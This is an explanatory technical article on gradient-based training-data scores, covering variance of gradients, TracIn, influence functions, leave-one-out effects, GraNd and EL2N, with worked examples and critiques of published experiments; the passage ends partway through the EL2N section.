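# Gradient-based scores for hard and influential training examples: variance of gradients and TracIn

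## Per-example gradients and the two questions they are used to answer

Gradient-based scores rank the individual examples in a neural network's training set. Some estimate how hard an example is for the network to learn, and others estimate how much an example changed the network's later predictions. Engineers use the rankings to find wrong labels, choose which data to keep, and trace an odd prediction back to the data behind it. All of the scores are computed from the gradients that individual examples produce during training.

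### How one example moves the weights

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier takes pixel values as input and returns one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

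The loss measures how badly the output for one example fits its label. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the labelled class. With the probabilities above, the loss is about 0.41 if the label is "cat" and 2.41 if the label is "truck".

Training lowers the average loss by changing the weights in small steps. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a small random group of training examples, a minibatch, and moves the weights a short way against the gradient of the group's average loss:

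$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \cdot \frac{1}{b}\sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla_w\, \ell(w_t, z)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights before step $t$, $B_t$ for the minibatch of $b$ examples, $z$ for one example with its label, $\ell$ for the loss, and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, which scales the step. Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, the batch update is an average of per-example gradients. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact to divide the effect of a step among the examples in its batch.

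Averaging hides how much the gradients of individual examples differ. If one image in a batch of two has a gradient of +4 for some weight and the other has −2, the weight moves as if both had +1. Standard training code computes only the average, so anyone who wants the separate gradients has to do extra work, usually after training. They can do this using checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save at intervals during the run. At a checkpoint, one can compute the gradient of any example, even one that was never in the training set. Garima and colleagues trained a classifier on the 50,000 small photos of CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class collection, for 270 passes in batches of 1,000. The run took 13,500 updates, and they later revisited nine points in it.

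### Parameter gradients and input gradients

In this literature, "gradient" can mean either of two derivatives. The parameter gradient, $\nabla_w \ell(w, z)$, measures how the loss on a fixed example $z$ changes with each weight. The input gradient, $\partial A_k / \partial x$, measures how the logit $A_k$ for class $k$ changes with each pixel of the image $x$ when the weights are fixed. For MNIST's handwritten digits, an input gradient has 784 entries, one per pixel, while a parameter gradient in the MNIST network that Garima and colleagues used has about 240,000.

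The contrast is easiest to see in a linear classifier, where the logit for class $k$ is $w_k \cdot x$. The input gradient of that logit is $w_k$, the same for every image. The parameter gradient of the loss with respect to $w_k$ is $(p_k - y_k)\,x$, where $p_k$ is the softmax probability of the class and $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. For the photo with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the multipliers on $x$ are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09 if the label is "cat". Changing the label to "truck" makes them 0.67, 0.24 and −0.91, so the gradient is much longer even though the image is the same.

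In a deep network, input gradients differ from image to image, but they still depend less directly on prediction error than parameter gradients do. The parameter gradient of the loss shrinks towards zero as the predicted probabilities approach the label. The input gradient of a logit isn't scaled by this error, so it can stay large on an image that the network classifies perfectly. The label only determines which logit to differentiate. GraNd, a difficulty score based on gradient length, and TracIn, the influence method of Garima and colleagues, both use parameter gradients. Variance of gradients (VoG), which measures how much an example's input gradient changes during training, uses input gradients.

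### Difficulty and influence

A difficulty score describes one example, while an influence score describes how a training example $z$ affects the loss or prediction on another example $z'$. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, point out that an example's influence can also change with the network's architecture, the training algorithm, the rest of the training set and even the random seed.

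Suppose a training set of animals and vehicles contains a photo of a cat labelled "dog". The many correctly labelled cats pull the weights in the opposite direction from this photo, so its loss stays high for much of training, and it is a hard example by most measures. Its influence depends on the test example. A gradient step on this photo tends to raise the loss on a similar cat, barely changes the loss on a truck, and may slightly lower the loss on a dog that looks like a cat.

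Now suppose the set also contains two nearly identical photos of one cat of a rare breed, both correctly labeled. Their gradients are almost the same, so a step on either photo lowers the loss on both, and any sensible difficulty score ranks them close together. Their influence on the prediction for a test photo of the same breed depends on how influence is defined. Deleting one copy and retraining barely changes the prediction, because the other copy remains, but if both are deleted the network may well get it wrong. Garima and colleagues object to measuring influence by deletion because it can assign almost no influence to copies that together matter a great deal. A method that credits each photo for the training steps it was used in assigns some influence to both. In practice, the risk is that someone discards every example with a small deletion effect and so removes both copies.

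Difficulty and influence overlap because large gradients contribute to both. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) shows that the influence formula for logistic regression, a linear two-class model, contains a factor that grows with the training example's own loss, so outliers can dominate. Garima and colleagues saw the same tendency with TracIn. They found that misclassified training examples appeared as strong influences on many different test examples, and filtered them out of some lists to get a clearer picture.

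### The leave-one-out effect

The most direct definition of influence is the leave-one-out effect. Train once on the full set to get weights $w$, train again without $z$ to get weights $w_{-z}$, and compare the loss on $z'$:

$$\mathrm{LOO}(z, z') = \ell(w_{-z}, z') - \ell(w, z')$$

A positive value means that the loss on $z'$ is higher without $z$, so $z$ helped. The definition works for any kind of model and needs no calculus.

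It also takes a lot of computation. Hammoudeh and Lowd count $n + 1$ training runs for a set of $n$ examples, or 60,001 for MNIST. They describe a method from Feldman and Zhang that needs less computation and trains each of several thousand networks on a random 70 per cent of the data. The estimate is the average loss on $z'$ of the networks trained without $z$, minus the average loss of those trained with it. This took 4,000 networks for MNIST, and it gives an average over many networks rather than the effect on the one network somebody wants to understand.

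The leave-one-out difference is also noisy. Training starts from random weights and visits the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different networks. The difference therefore mixes the effect of the missing example, which is usually tiny among thousands of others, with random variation between the two runs. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the error slowly, since halving it takes four times as many runs.

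Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether the effect of removing one training image can be distinguished from the variation between training runs. They trained a small convolutional network on 150 images of three MNIST digits, and another on 500 CIFAR-10 images. For each training image, they compared ten runs with it and ten without it, keeping five late checkpoints from every run. They then tested whether the mean effect differed from zero for each pair of training and test images. The p-values averaged 0.331 for MNIST and 0.692 for CIFAR-10, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. If removing an image never had any effect, the p-values from a well-calibrated test would average 0.5.

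Much of the noise came from the starting weights. When the runs shared them and only the batches varied, the digits average fell to 0.025, though the CIFAR-10 average stayed at 0.487. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a larger model, a vision transformer tuned through small added layers, and it averaged 0.786 on the same digits with only the batches varying. These are toy training sets, and the result can't simply be extrapolated to larger ones, because the variation first rose and then fell as the sets grew. By the time it fell, the effects themselves were small for every pair. In most of their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs with a stable effect, but these were rare, and they recommend trusting influence estimates only for such pairs.

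Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible networks, and the effect of removing an example as a change in that distribution. In a small regression task, removing one training point shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run, so a ranking by mean leave-one-out effect would place that point low.

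### The classical influence function

Koh and Liang brought an older statistical tool, the influence function, to modern machine learning in order to estimate leave-one-out effects without retraining. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out the derivation in steps. Let $w^*$ be the weights that minimise the average training loss, and give the example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in that loss. The minimum moves. At a minimum the total gradient is zero, and it has to remain zero as $\epsilon$ grows, which determines how the weights respond:

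$$\frac{dw^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_w \ell(w^*, z)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Every example has weight $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on $z'$ gives the estimate:

$$\mathrm{IF}(z, z') = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_w \ell(w^*, z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_w \ell(w^*, z)$$

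Koh and Liang's own version has a minus sign and no $1/n$, because it describes adding weight to $z$ instead of removing it.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight $w$, the data are the numbers 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the loss on each number $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w - x)^2$. The best weight is the mean, 2, and the curvature is 1. The gradient for the example 10 is 2 − 10 = −8, so the formula predicts that removing it shifts the weight by −8/5 = −1.6. Retraining without it gives a weight of 0, a shift of −2. The two differ because the formula assumes that the effect of a tiny reweighting scales linearly up to full removal. The difference shrinks toward zero as the data set grows.

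The inverse Hessian distinguishes this method from a plain comparison of two gradients. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of one point. They tested its role with logistic regression on images of the digits 1 and 7. When they left the Hessian out, every training image with the test image's label was scored as helpful and every image with the other label as harmful, because pixel values are never negative. When they included it, many of the harmful images had the same label as the test image. The pattern without the Hessian holds at any setting of the weights, so summing plain gradient products over a whole training run would not remove it for this model.

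The formula works well for models that satisfy the assumptions. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model on all ten MNIST digits, then retrained it after removing, one at a time, the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on a misclassified test image. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes. When they checked a convolutional network, however, they continued training from the existing weights after each removal, which is a less demanding test than retraining from scratch.

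The assumptions are that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex (curving upwards in every direction). *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that neural networks usually violate them, because their loss surfaces often have flat or downward-curving directions and training rarely runs to convergence. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal so that it can be inverted, but such fixes also move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd report an argument by Bae and colleagues that, in deep networks, the formula instead comes closer to the effect of removing an example while keeping the network's predictions near their old values.

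The Hessian is also very large, with more than 57 billion entries for the 240,000-weight MNIST network. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by approximating its product with a test gradient, but they must repeat the calculation for each new test example. TracIn needs neither the Hessian nor the assumption that training reached an optimum. It sums products of training and test gradients over the course of training, so it describes what happened in one run and does not directly estimate the effect of deleting an example.

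### Comparing two rankings

A difficulty score, an influence estimate and a measured change in loss come in different units, so researchers often compare only the order in which they place the examples. The Spearman correlation does this. It replaces each value by its rank and correlates the ranks, giving 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, the formula is

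$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of example $i$ and $n$ is the number of examples. If two scores order five photos identically except for swapping the top two, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.9. The Pearson correlation, its common companion, uses the values themselves and measures how well a straight line relates them.

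Retraining takes so much compute that these comparisons often rest on very few cases. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Koh and Liang reported theirs for a single test example, and a later paper by Guo and colleagues used ten. Repeating a run can also reorder the scores. *f-INE* (2025) reports that scores from influence functions and TracIn vary considerably when only the shuffling of the training data changes. A high correlation can also hide a disagreement that matters to the user. Reversing the top ten in a list of a thousand leaves the Spearman correlation with the original list above 0.99999, but someone with time to inspect only three examples would look at three different ones.

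## Variance of gradients: how much an example's input gradient changes during training

Variance of gradients (VoG) ranks examples by difficulty using checkpoints from a single training run. Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker proposed it in *Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients* (2020) for people who audit large datasets by hand and have time to check only a small share of the images. They hypothesized that a network's response to an easy image settles early in training, while its response to a hard image keeps changing. To measure this change, they compute the image's input gradient at several checkpoints and take the variance. A revised version of the paper appeared at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2022.

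### Computing the score

Researchers often draw an input gradient as a heat map over the image, called a saliency map, to show which pixels affect a prediction most. A saliency map describes one image at one checkpoint. VoG reduces a series of these maps to a single number:

1. Choose a class for the image, either the labelled one or the one the network predicts. At each of $K$ checkpoints, compute the gradient of that class's logit with respect to every pixel.
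2. Average the gradient over the three colour channels, which leaves one number per pixel and checkpoint. For a CIFAR-10 photo, this gives a 32 × 32 map at each checkpoint.
3. For each pixel, compute the variance of its $K$ numbers.
4. Average the variances over all $N$ pixels to get the raw score.
5. Subtract the mean raw score of the image's class and divide by the standard deviation within that class.

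In symbols, with $S_{t,i}$ for the averaged gradient at pixel $i$ and checkpoint $t$:

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} S_{t,i}, \qquad V_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}(S_{t,i}-\mu_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{VoG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i$$

For example, suppose an image with two pixels has gradients (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) at three checkpoints. The left pixel's gradient has a mean of 2 and deviations of −1, 0 and 1, so its variance is 2/3. The right pixel's gradient never changes, so its variance is 0. The raw score is the average of the two variances, 1/3. If the images in the same class have a mean score of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the normalised score is about 1.33.

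Variance of gradients takes little computation to score. Each image has its own pixels, so one backward pass gives a separate input gradient for every image in a batch, whereas parameter gradients come out averaged over the batch. Scoring a dataset at three checkpoints therefore takes about three passes over the data and no new training. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with the c-score of Jiang and colleagues, another difficulty ranking, which can require training up to 20,000 networks per dataset.

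Using the predicted class makes it possible to score unlabeled test images. But the class has to stay the same across checkpoints, or the variance will mix the gradients of two different logits.

Averaging over colours loses some information. Suppose the logit rises with the red value of a pixel and falls equally fast with its blue value. The average gradient is zero and stays zero if both slopes double, so VoG doesn't capture the logit's growing sensitivity to the difference between red and blue.

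Class normalisation also loses information. Before normalising, Agarwal and colleagues compared each class's average score with the network's error rate on that class's test images. The correlation was 0.65 across the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 0.59 across the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, a companion set of small photos. After normalisation every class averages zero, so you can use the scores to find unusual images within a class but not to tell whether one class is harder than another.

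### The square root in the printed equation

The published formula for the per-pixel variance differs slightly from the one above. It has a square root over the factor $1/K$ and nothing else:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{K}(S_{t,i}-\mu_i)^2$$

Read literally, this multiplies every variance by $\sqrt{K}$, so the two-pixel image would score 0.58 instead of 0.33. As long as every image uses the same number of checkpoints, the factor does not change their order, and class normalisation cancels it completely. Only raw scores are affected, and the factor is more than three times as large for 32 checkpoints as for 3.

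*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024), a benchmark of difficulty scores, extends the root over the whole sum, so each pixel contributes a standard deviation. This can change the ranking. The two-pixel image scores 0.33 with variances and 0.41 with standard deviations. A second image, whose pixels both have gradients of 1, 2 and 2, has a variance of 2/9 at each pixel. It scores 0.22 with variances, which ranks it below the first image, and 0.47 with standard deviations, which ranks it above. Using standard deviations raises the rank of images whose gradient changes a little everywhere relative to images where it changes a lot in a few places.

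The code that Agarwal and colleagues released for their toy experiment also offers a choice of raw scores, class-normalised scores or the absolute values of class-normalised scores. Taking absolute values gives an image with unusually low variance the same score as one with unusually high variance. Anyone reproducing a published VoG result should check the scripts to see where the square root is applied and whether the scores keep their sign.

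The sign of the score may affect which images the CVPR paper shows as "lowest VoG". Agarwal and colleagues print a score above each of the 25 lowest-ranked and 25 highest-ranked ImageNet test images. The low scores run from 0.0000 to 0.0006, and the high ones reach 6.21. Signed class-normalised scores average zero, so the lowest should be well below zero, but the printed numbers look like absolute values. If they are, the "lowest VoG" images are those with scores closest to their class average, and the images whose gradients changed least are somewhere in the middle of the ranking.

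### What the score responds to

VoG measures how much the local slope of a class score changes during training, not the loss. An image's slope can barely change while its loss stays high, or keep changing while its loss is close to zero. Agarwal and colleagues justify the method by arguing that hard examples keep dominating the updates to the network. But updates depend on parameter gradients, so the argument also has to assume that an update driven by a hard image changes the logit's slope more near that image than elsewhere. This is plausible, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

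The score also depends on how large the slope is. Suppose an image's saliency map keeps its pattern during training and only changes in strength, so that $S_{t,i} = c_t\,s_i$ for some fixed map $s$. The formula then reduces to

$$\mathrm{VoG} = \mathrm{Var}(c_t)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^2$$

and the image with the strongest map gets the highest score. The worked example was a case of this kind, since the gradient tripled without changing direction. Multiplying all the logits by the same number never changes the predicted class, but it changes every slope. Networks trained with cross-entropy often continue to increase their logits after they classify the training images correctly, so part of a VoG score may reflect growing confidence and have little to do with difficulty.

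In a linear model, VoG can't rank examples within a class, because the input gradient of a class's logit is just that class's weights. These weights change during training, but they are the same for every image, easy or hard, so all images in the class get the same raw score and class normalisation divides zero by zero. Adding more linear layers doesn't help, because the model is still linear.

Most image classifiers put a ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, between layers. These networks are piecewise linear, and the borders between pieces are where units switch on or off. Two images that share a piece at every checkpoint get the same raw score for the same logit, even if one is much closer to the decision boundary. Their raw scores for that logit can differ only if a border separates them at some checkpoint, and the borders move during training.

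Agarwal and colleagues first tested VoG on points in a plane drawn from two round Gaussian clusters. They trained a network with one hidden layer of ten units for 15 epochs, or passes over the training data. The points nearest the boundary between the clusters are the hardest to classify, and these got the highest VoG scores. The appendix calls the network linear, which can't be literally true if the scores vary with distance from the boundary, although the boundary it learned was a straight line. The network classified every test point correctly, so the experiment shows that VoG can find borderline points but doesn't show whether it finds errors.

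### Test error by VoG score

For the main experiments, Agarwal and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 350 epochs, computing input gradients every ten epochs. They trained the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photos in 1,000 classes, and saved 32 checkpoints. The networks misclassified 10.4 per cent of the test images on CIFAR-10, 33.1 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 23.3 per cent on ImageNet. Agarwal and colleagues then divided the test images into tenths by VoG score and compared their error rates.

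Error rose with VoG on all three datasets and was highest in the top tenth. The pattern held across five separately trained CIFAR-10 networks. On ImageNet, the plotted errors ranged only from roughly 22 to 27 per cent when the score used checkpoints from the whole run, but from roughly 15 to 27.5 per cent when it used only the last three. The late checkpoints therefore look considerably more useful for choosing which images to inspect, although Agarwal and colleagues describe the two versions as minimally different.

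The gap is larger at the extremes of the ImageNet ranking. The network misclassified 15 of the 25 test images with the highest displayed scores, labelling a bee as a paintbrush and a monarch butterfly as a fountain pen. It misclassified three of the 25 with the lowest scores, all near misses such as "tub" for "bathtub". It classified the other ten high-scoring images correctly, including a pug and a warthog, so a very high score does not mean that the prediction is wrong.

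Images with low VoG scores usually show the object centred on a plain, often white background. High-scoring images are more often cluttered or blurred, with the object partly hidden, seen from above or cropped very close. Agarwal and colleagues selected these images by score and described them by eye, but did not measure how often clutter or cropping occurs at each level of VoG.

The abstract also states that restricting evaluation to test images with low VoG "improves the model's generalization performance". This restriction raises the measured accuracy because error rises with VoG, but it doesn't change the model. The result could still be useful for a classifier that refers uncertain cases to a person, though the system would have to keep several checkpoints and compute a gradient at each one for every new image. The plots show error by VoG alone, so they don't show whether this extra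 computation gives better results than ranking images by the network's confidence.

### The reversal between early and late training

When Agarwal and colleagues computed VoG from the first three epochs, the relation with error reversed, and images with high scores had lower error rates than images with low scores. Test accuracy was still low at this point, at 44.65 per cent on CIFAR-10, 14.16 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 51.87 per cent on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the network misclassified most images even among those with high scores.

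They think the ranking reverses during training because early updates depend mainly on easy examples. As the network learns an easy image, the image's input gradient changes quickly and then settles. By the last epochs, most of the remaining change comes from hard examples, so these score higher.

One of their observations doesn't fit this explanation well. In the "apple" class of CIFAR-100, the images with the lowest early scores were disproportionately red apples, which they interpret as a colour bias early in training. Red apples ought to be among the easiest apples, so by this explanation they should have had high early scores. If the network learned to recognise red almost from the first updates, its gradients for those images might have stopped changing before the first checkpoint, but this is a guess that the experiment didn't test.

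Agarwal and colleagues also specify a learning rate of 0.001 for the reversal on the two CIFAR datasets. Their standard CIFAR recipe starts at 0.1, a hundred times higher, and reaches 0.001 only at epoch 250. A network trained at ordinary rates may pass through the early phase too quickly for three checkpoints to capture it, or may not show it at all.

The meaning of a VoG ranking can depend on which checkpoints are used. Different phases of training can rank the images in opposite orders, so a score that covers the whole run depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase. Agarwal and colleagues recommend using checkpoints from the end of training to find atypical examples. Their released ImageNet example uses steps 30,024, 31,275 and 32,000 of a 32,000-step run. Someone who computes VoG after a short trial run to save time could end up inspecting the easiest images instead.

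### Shuffled labels and memorisation

A large network can memorise wrong labels, after which its loss on those training images doesn't reveal the errors. VoG might still reveal them, because it uses the history of training as well as the final state. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues shuffled the labels of 20 per cent of the training images and trained a network from scratch until it fitted every label. They compared the VoG scores of the images with shuffled labels with those of the rest, using checkpoints from across training.

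On CIFAR-10, the mean VoG score was 0.85 for images with shuffled labels and 0.62 for the others, with standard deviations of 0.75 and 0.54. A t-test gave a p-value below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference in means at least this large less than once in a thousand times. CIFAR-100 gave the same result. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that VoG is "discriminative at distinguishing between memorized and non-memorized examples".

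The test supports only the weaker claim that the two groups' average scores differ, and doesn't show how well the score separates one image from another. The CIFAR-10 comparison involved 10,000 shuffled images and 40,000 untouched ones. With groups of that size, the standard error of the difference is about 0.008, so a difference of only 0.03 would also have given a p-value below 0.001.

The means and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of that. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed, the score of a random shuffled image minus that of a random clean one would have a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.92. The shuffled image would score higher about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Under the same assumption, someone who inspected the top tenth of the ranking would find that about 45 per cent of the images had shuffled labels, a little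 over twice the rate in the whole set, but would miss more than three quarters of the shuffled images.

These figures are approximate because the real distributions are probably skewed. The standard deviations are almost as large as the means, so if scores can't be negative, much of the spread must come from a long tail of high values. The top of the ranking could therefore contain more or fewer shuffled labels than estimated. Given the reversal, using only late checkpoints might also improve the score.

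### Images from outside the training distribution

Agarwal and colleagues also tested VoG as an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and scored MNIST-C, a set of similar digits with 15 types of corruption, such as blur and noise. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random outlier ahead of a random normal image. Chance is 50 per cent, and the estimate of 60 per cent for shuffled labels is on the same scale.

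VoG reached an average AUROC of 85.42, ahead of seven of the nine other methods. The best of those seven, which models the data with Gaussian distributions, reached 80.57. The two that scored higher were an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct normal images, at 89.89, and a version with adversarial training, at 95.93. Agarwal and colleagues point out that both require an additional model trained on uncorrupted data and are hard to scale beyond small images, whereas VoG reuses existing checkpoints. VoG was also fairly consistent across the 15 corruptions, with a standard deviation of 10.28, compared with 18.52 for the plain autoencoder. Their headline 9.26 per cent improvement in precision is relative to the nine methods together, several of which are weak.

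Agarwal and colleagues also trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and measured how well VoG separated CIFAR-10 test images from images in five other datasets. The baseline was the network's highest softmax probability, which takes one forward pass and no gradients. Each cell in the table below gives the AUROC of VoG, followed by that of the baseline.

| Outside images | Wide ResNet | ResNet-18 | DenseNet |
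|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 89.0 / 80.9 | 87.6 / 86.8 | 93.1 / 91.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.2 / 78.1 | 85.1 / 92.7 | 88.2 / 95.8 |
| iSUN scenes | 93.3 / 87.8 | 92.3 / 85.5 | 92.5 / 92.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 92.8 / 88.4 | 91.6 / 84.7 | 90.6 / 91.3 |
| LSUN scenes | 93.5 / 90.4 | 92.3 / 84.3 | 93.0 / 92.9 |

VoG won 11 of the 15 comparisons, with an average gain of 2.62 points. The gain depended heavily on the network. VoG gained 6.2 points on Wide ResNet and 3.0 on ResNet-18, but lost 1.4 on DenseNet. VoG's own average stayed within two points across the three networks, so most of the variation came from the baseline. On two of the networks, VoG was more than seven points worse at recognising pure noise, even though noise looks nothing like a photo to a person. This is probably because an image far from the training data can lie in a region where the logits are almost linear and change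 little between checkpoints.

The result was much weaker on ImageNet-O, a set of photos chosen because classifiers confidently assign them to one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, although their subjects belong to none. Agarwal and colleagues found 30 per cent of these photos in the top quarter of VoG scores and 24 per cent in the bottom quarter. A score unrelated to the task would put about 25 per cent in each. Choosing photos this way makes ImageNet-O hard for any detector based on confidence, so some decline is unsurprising, but a person who inspected only the top quarter would miss 70 per cent of the photos.

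It is also somewhat unclear whether high or low VoG scores mark outliers. Agarwal and colleagues multiply the scores by −1 to compute one of their precision measures with outliers as the positive class. Taken literally, this treats low VoG as the sign of an outlier, but the ImageNet-O result points slightly the other way. A user could find out which applies to a particular network by first scoring a few known outliers.

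### One score for several kinds of difficulty

High VoG scores can come from wrong labels, corrupted images and unusual but valid photos. An engineer would correct a wrong label and might delete an image that doesn't belong in the dataset, but would usually keep a photo from a rare viewpoint and perhaps collect more like it. Seedat and colleagues stress that difficulty scores can't identify which kind of difficulty a dataset contains. A person therefore has to look at the images before anyone acts on a VoG ranking, because deleting the top tenth automatically would remove valid rare cases along with the errors.

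Seedat and colleagues compared 13 scores, including VoG, by planting known hard examples in MNIST and CIFAR-10. These examples included several types of wrong labels, corrupted images, unrelated images, and images made atypical by shifting or magnifying them. The study covered more than 14,000 setups, varying the share of hard examples and repeating the tests with two networks and three random seeds. Unrelated images and labels changed uniformly at random were comparatively easy to detect. Atypical images were harder to detect, although this kind stands out in VoG's published picture grids.

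Scores based on the network's confidence during training did best overall. Gradient-based scores did well when hard examples were rare, but fell behind simpler methods that need less compute as the proportion of hard examples grew. Seedat and colleagues give GraNd, which is based on gradient length, as their example, but they put VoG in the same group and found no statistically significant differences between scores within a group. They recommend using difficulty scores only when the proportion of hard examples is low. A dataset with 20 per cent wrong labels, as in the shuffling experiment, may already be an unfavourable case.

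Some uses of VoG need only a ranking of examples, such as curriculum learning, in which a network sees easy examples first and harder ones later. *Human not in the loop* (2023) used VoG to order elbow X-rays for a fracture classifier, in place of difficulty ratings from medical experts, which take time to collect and depend on each rater's experience. The cause of a high score matters here too, because a mislabelled X-ray with a high score would go into the last stage along with the difficult fractures.

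### Applying VoG to text

Agarwal and colleagues describe VoG as independent of the domain because it needs only gradients from the model. Apart from the points in a plane, their experiments use only images. Text requires a change to the first step because a word, unlike a pixel, has no numeric value to change slightly. A language model first converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the class logit has a gradient with respect to those numbers.

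For text, tokens take the place of pixels, and embedding dimensions take the place of colour channels. For a film review of 50 tokens with 768-dimensional embeddings, each checkpoint gives a 50 × 768 table of gradients. Averaging over the dimensions leaves one number per token. The raw score is the variance of each token's number across checkpoints, averaged over the 50 tokens. Normalisation then compares this score with those of other reviews in the same class.

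Each of these steps works less well for text than for images. Averaging 768 positive and negative entries cancels far more of the gradient than averaging three colours. Computing each entry's variance before averaging avoids the cancellation but gives a different score. Programs also often pad short texts with empty tokens so that every text in a batch has the same length, which can distort the score. If the logit ignores the padding, the gradient at the padding tokens is always zero, so a ten-token sentence padded to 100 tokens gets only a tenth of the score it would have without padding. Short texts will then look easy unless the average covers only the real tokens.

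Embeddings are also weights, and they usually change during training. An image has the same pixels at every checkpoint, so any change in its input gradient comes from the network. A sentence's embeddings can change between checkpoints, and its gradient then changes partly because it is computed at a different point. Freezing the embeddings removes this effect but trains a slightly different model. The recommendation to use late checkpoints is also harder to apply to text, because many text classifiers fine-tune a pretrained language model for only a few epochs, so the first three epochs may also be the last three.

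## Gradient norms and prediction errors as measures of difficulty

VoG tracks an image's input gradient across several checkpoints. GraNd, short for "gradient normed", uses the length of the parameter gradient at a single point in training, averaged over several runs. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite proposed it in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021), along with EL2N, a score that takes less compute and uses only the prediction error. They wanted to prune datasets by deleting the examples a network can do without and training later networks on the rest.

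### Gradient length as a limit on influence

Let $g_t(x,y)$ be the parameter gradient of the loss on an example at time $t$. The score is its expected length:

$$\mathrm{GraNd}_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_t(x,y)\rVert_2$$

A vector's norm, or length, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The expectation is over everything that differs between training runs, such as the starting weights and the order of the batches. Paul and colleagues estimate it by averaging over ten runs.

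They justify the score with a lemma about one training step. Suppose the step uses a set $S$ of examples, and treat the weights as moving continuously with velocity $-\eta \sum_{j \in S} g_j$, where $g_j$ is the gradient of example $j$. By the chain rule, the loss on any example with gradient $g^*$ then falls at the rate

$$\Delta(S) = \eta\, g^* \cdot \sum_{j \in S} g_j$$

Removing example $j$ deletes one term from the sum. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

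$$\lvert \Delta(S) - \Delta(S \setminus j) \rvert = \eta\,\lvert g^* \cdot g_j\rvert \le c\,\lVert g_j\rVert, \qquad c = \eta\,\lVert g^*\rVert$$

The constant $c$ depends on the example whose loss is falling, but not on the one removed. Ranking the training examples by gradient norm therefore also ranks them by the upper limit on their effect on any other example.

Under this bound, an example with a short gradient can't have much effect in that step, but one with a long gradient may have none. If $g^*$ is (1, 0), removing a gradient of (0, 5) has no effect, but removing a gradient of (1, 0) has one, even though it is a fifth as long. Long gradients can also cancel. Two nearly identical photos labelled "cat" and "dog" may both score high even though their effects on the weights largely offset each other. Paul and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the bound is loose for this reason.

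The lemma also covers only one step from fixed weights, so it doesn't describe how removing an example would change the rest of training. When the two examples are the same, the dot product is the squared gradient norm. Adding up these squared norms over training gives self-influence, which has its own section below.

### From gradients to prediction errors

EL2N comes from writing the gradient as a sum over classes. Let $\psi_k$ be the gradient of the logit for class $k$ with respect to the weights. With the cross-entropy loss,

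$$g(x,y) = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\psi_k$$

where $p_k$ is again the predicted probability of class $k$ and $y_k$ its 0-or-1 label. The squared length of this sum contains a product $\psi_k \cdot \psi_l$ for every pair of classes. If the logit gradients are orthogonal, the products between different classes vanish. If they also all have the same length $a$, what remains is $a^2 \sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2$. If $a$ is the same for every example too, it doesn't affect the ranking and can be dropped:

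$$\mathrm{EL2N}_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert p - y\rVert_2$$

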